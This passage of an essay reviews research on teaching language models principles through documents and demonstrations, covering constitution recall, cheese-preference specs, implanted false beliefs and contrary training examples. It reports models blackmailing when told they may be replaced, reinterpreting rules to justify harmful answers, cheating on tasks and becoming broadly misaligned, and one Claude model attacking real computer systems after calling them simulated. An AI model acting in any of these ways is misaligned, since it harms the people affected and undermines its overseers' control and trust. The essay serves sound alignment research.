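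- how accurately the model answered factual questions about the constitution;
- how well its answers to open-ended questions about values and beliefs agreed with the constitution;
- how often it resorted to blackmail in the test.

The models were trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. Those that recalled the constitution better also gave open-ended answers closer to it, and blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

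Conduct improved along with recall, which is evidence that the documents taught more than recitation. It is weaker evidence that knowledge of the constitution improved conduct. Models trained on more of the documents were also trained on more descriptions of Claude behaving well, and those descriptions could have improved conduct while the quotations improved recall. A more informative comparison would use models trained on equally many descriptions of good conduct and vary only how well they recall the text.

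A model's recall of its principles can also improve without a matching change in its values. Kutasov and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not the open-ended scores, and say they don't fully understand why. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar result from trying Anthropic's methods on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked models questions such as "What are three important values?" and counted how many of the intended traits they mentioned. Models trained on documents about these traits listed more of them, but at first didn't reliably show them in conversation.

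After several weeks of work, Google DeepMind did improve its model's behaviour. Training on sample conversations improved the scores on all four of its safety tests, and training on documents improved most of them. Google DeepMind was also testing its own model, but it has no obvious reason to overstate how well a rival's methods work. Its experience suggests that a model can pass a test of recall well before its behaviour changes, just as Aristotle thought beginners could repeat a science before it had become part of them.

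Kutasov and colleagues report another finding that raises some doubt about internalisation. The models answered questions about values differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". This difference remained when the training included conversations with good answers about values, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is not fully attached to the character called Claude. Seneca made a similar complaint about men who could report what Zeno said but had nothing of their own to say.

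The difference in Opus 4.5's answers may simply reflect the wording of the question. The model was probably trained on many conversations in which someone asks a person or another chatbot "what do you think", whereas the name Claude points directly to the documents about the constitution. Despite the difference in its answers, Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's tests.

### What a preference for cream cheese can teach

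In Kant's example, an honest shopkeeper and a self-interested one both give correct change, so an apprentice watching either could not tell which motive to copy. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that demonstrations leave models with the same problem, and that training on documents can solve it.

The researchers wrote two model specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. In one spec, the model preferred these cheeses because it valued affordable things, and in the other because it valued American things. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, each on documents about a different spec, and then trained both on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences.

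The copy trained on documents about affordability then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The other copy supported more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations about cheese were identical for both copies, so they can't explain this difference. But the documents had a weaker effect without the conversations, so the examples of conduct in them also contributed.

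The experiment shows that a model can take its reason from one source and its conduct from another, then apply the reason to cases that neither source covered. This is one of the abilities Hills requires for moral understanding. But the models only stated preferences and opinions, and they didn't have to give anything up to do so.

Li and colleagues then used the test in which an agent learns that it may be replaced. Their spec for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited information should be wary of deciding that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They tested two models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

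| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents followed by demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues say that neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to the two together. This is true of Qwen2.5, but less so of Qwen3, whose rate of misbehaviour fell to 14 per cent without any documents. When the researchers gave Qwen3 many more demonstrations with reasoning, up to 80,000, it almost stopped misbehaving with or without the documents. Models given documents needed between 10 and 60 times fewer demonstrations to do equally well, but for Qwen3 at least, enough demonstrations with reasoning seem able to replace the documents.

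### Reasons compared with more rules

Seneca and Aristo disagreed about whether people who have the doctrine behind detailed precepts also need the precepts. Li and colleagues tested a similar question on language models, using three specs that shared the same five rules. One spec contained only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and all the models received the same amount of training.

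Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Explanations were better at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

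Aristo argued that precepts would have to be endless because situations are. Policy misuse persisted among models with subrules, which gives him some support, but the subrules did help, as Seneca would have expected. The models received demonstrations with each spec, so these results don't show what explanations can do by themselves.

### How deeply a model believes what it has read

Researchers have examined more closely whether a model believes what it learns from documents, but mainly for factual claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models falsehoods, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They proposed three criteria for how deeply a model believes something.

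One is generality, meaning that the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. The researchers asked a model to write a program for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens would presumably wear out sooner. Another is robustness. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue with it for four turns. The last criterion is about internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside the model as it processes a sentence. They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones by these patterns, then checked how it classified the new claim.

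Models that had read thousands of documents about a falsehood usually met all three criteria, as long as the falsehood was plausible. They wrote 450°F into their programs, and when the second model argued with them, they often tried to persuade it that the claim was true. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. A model that was only given the claim in its instructions used it in tasks but often gave it up when questioned, so it was closer to a reciter. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that special training makes models more likely to believe such instructions, but that they still resist argument less well than models trained on documents.

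Training on documents worked less well for blatant falsehoods. One model was taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the cube to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a passage that made this claim, it picked out the claim. Schwitzgebel would probably say of this model, as he does of Juliet, that it is not quite right to call it a believer or a non-believer.

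Generality and robustness resemble marks of conviction in people, who apply a principle to new cases and keep to it under pressure. The internal patterns are a more unusual criterion. An observer could inspect them before the model acts, so they might help predict its conduct without circularity, but at present they are hard to interpret. Classifiers that Slocum and colleagues trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods found most of them but missed the most plausible. The researchers point out, however, that a model may represent a claim unusually and still believe it.

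Slocum and colleagues say that they did not test beliefs about what one ought to do. Such beliefs may be harder to implant than a false baking temperature, which a model gains nothing by correcting, because a model that has learned not to cheat may get a higher score by cheating. The success with false facts also shows that a deeply held belief can be wrong, and a developer could implant a bad principle by the same method.

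### A few contrary examples

In September 2026 Baines, Bostock and colleagues, a group outside the large developers, tested how well principles a model learns from documents survive later training (*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*). They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. A charter tells the clerk to choose among the qualified crews by rules of fairness, such as preferring the crew with the fewest runs that year, and never mentions cost. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable.

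When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined what the model learned from ambiguous examples. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

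The two models were almost indistinguishable in conversation, so an interviewer would have had no reason to trust one more than the other. Both could recite the charter's clauses, and they were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit.

The 164 examples could outweigh so many documents because they were the only examples in which fairness and profit conflicted, and profit won in all of them. A clerk who had studied the charter, and then saw his manager choose the cheaper crew every time it mattered, might well conclude that nobody in the office meant it, yet still praise it to visitors. The result matters in practice because a real developer can't be sure that its training contains no such examples.

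The models did differ in a test of sacrifice, in which Baines and colleagues varied how much more the fair crew cost. As the price rose, the model without the contrary examples kept choosing the fair crew, while the other abandoned the charter more often.

The researchers also tested whether documents could teach a rule that the later examples never showed, by including two of the charter's seven clauses only in the documents. After training on documents about these clauses, one model followed them 53 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent, and another 37 per cent, up from 26 per cent. The improvement was smaller when the researchers removed worked examples from the documents and left only descriptions. Part of what a model learns by reading about a principle may therefore come from demonstrations in the text, which is another reason for caution about Anthropic's comparison of recall and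 conduct.

In a version with reinforcement learning, a model that reasoned before choosing often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers can't yet tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, quoting the charter is no better evidence of knowledge than the drunk man's reciting Empedocles.

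The charter is artificial, and a rule about whose turn it is to sail may be easier to dislodge than a rule against blackmail. Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once. They used published methods and expect that the large developers have better ones.

### When training rewards the opposite

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training a model on the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the constitution. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating earns a high score.

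Even training that is neutral about values can weaken the effect of documents. In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported that training a model on 230,000 fictional accounts of AIs behaving well improved its answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations. But after further training in mathematics and programming, the model behaved no better as an agent than one trained on accounts of AIs behaving badly, or one trained on neither. This conflicts with Anthropic's success with stories, but OpenAI used a different collection, did not teach the model a spec, and left out the usual safety training. Demonstrations of good conduct, which Li and colleagues found important, might have changed the result.

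Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good conduct, depending on what the rewards favour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations improved OpenAI's models in areas the training had not covered, and that the improvement persisted when people or programs tried to undo it.

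Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks when rewards favour it sometimes start to misbehave in other ways too. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to limit this effect by training models on documents that said this kind of cheating was acceptable. They hoped the models would then not treat cheating as a step towards worse behaviour. The models did describe cheating more favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat.

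In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small OpenAI model to follow a constitution, using documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and then rewarded it for breaking the rules. It learned to break them. When it gave harmful answers, it nearly always argued in its written reasoning that the rules did not cover the request, for instance because a weapon was only a small one. The original model, after the same rewards, more often gave no justification. Training on the constitution had therefore made the model more likely to justify its harmful answers, but had not been enough to make it refuse.

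Giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference in this experiment. Li and colleagues found that explanations greatly reduced such reinterpretation, but their models had received no reward for breaking the rules. The reasons in this experiment were also poor. One constitution told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, but someone who accepts this and thinks nobody will find out can still help a thief use a stolen credit card.

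Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards of this kind may partly explain real incidents in which models broke rules they knew. In one, a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated.
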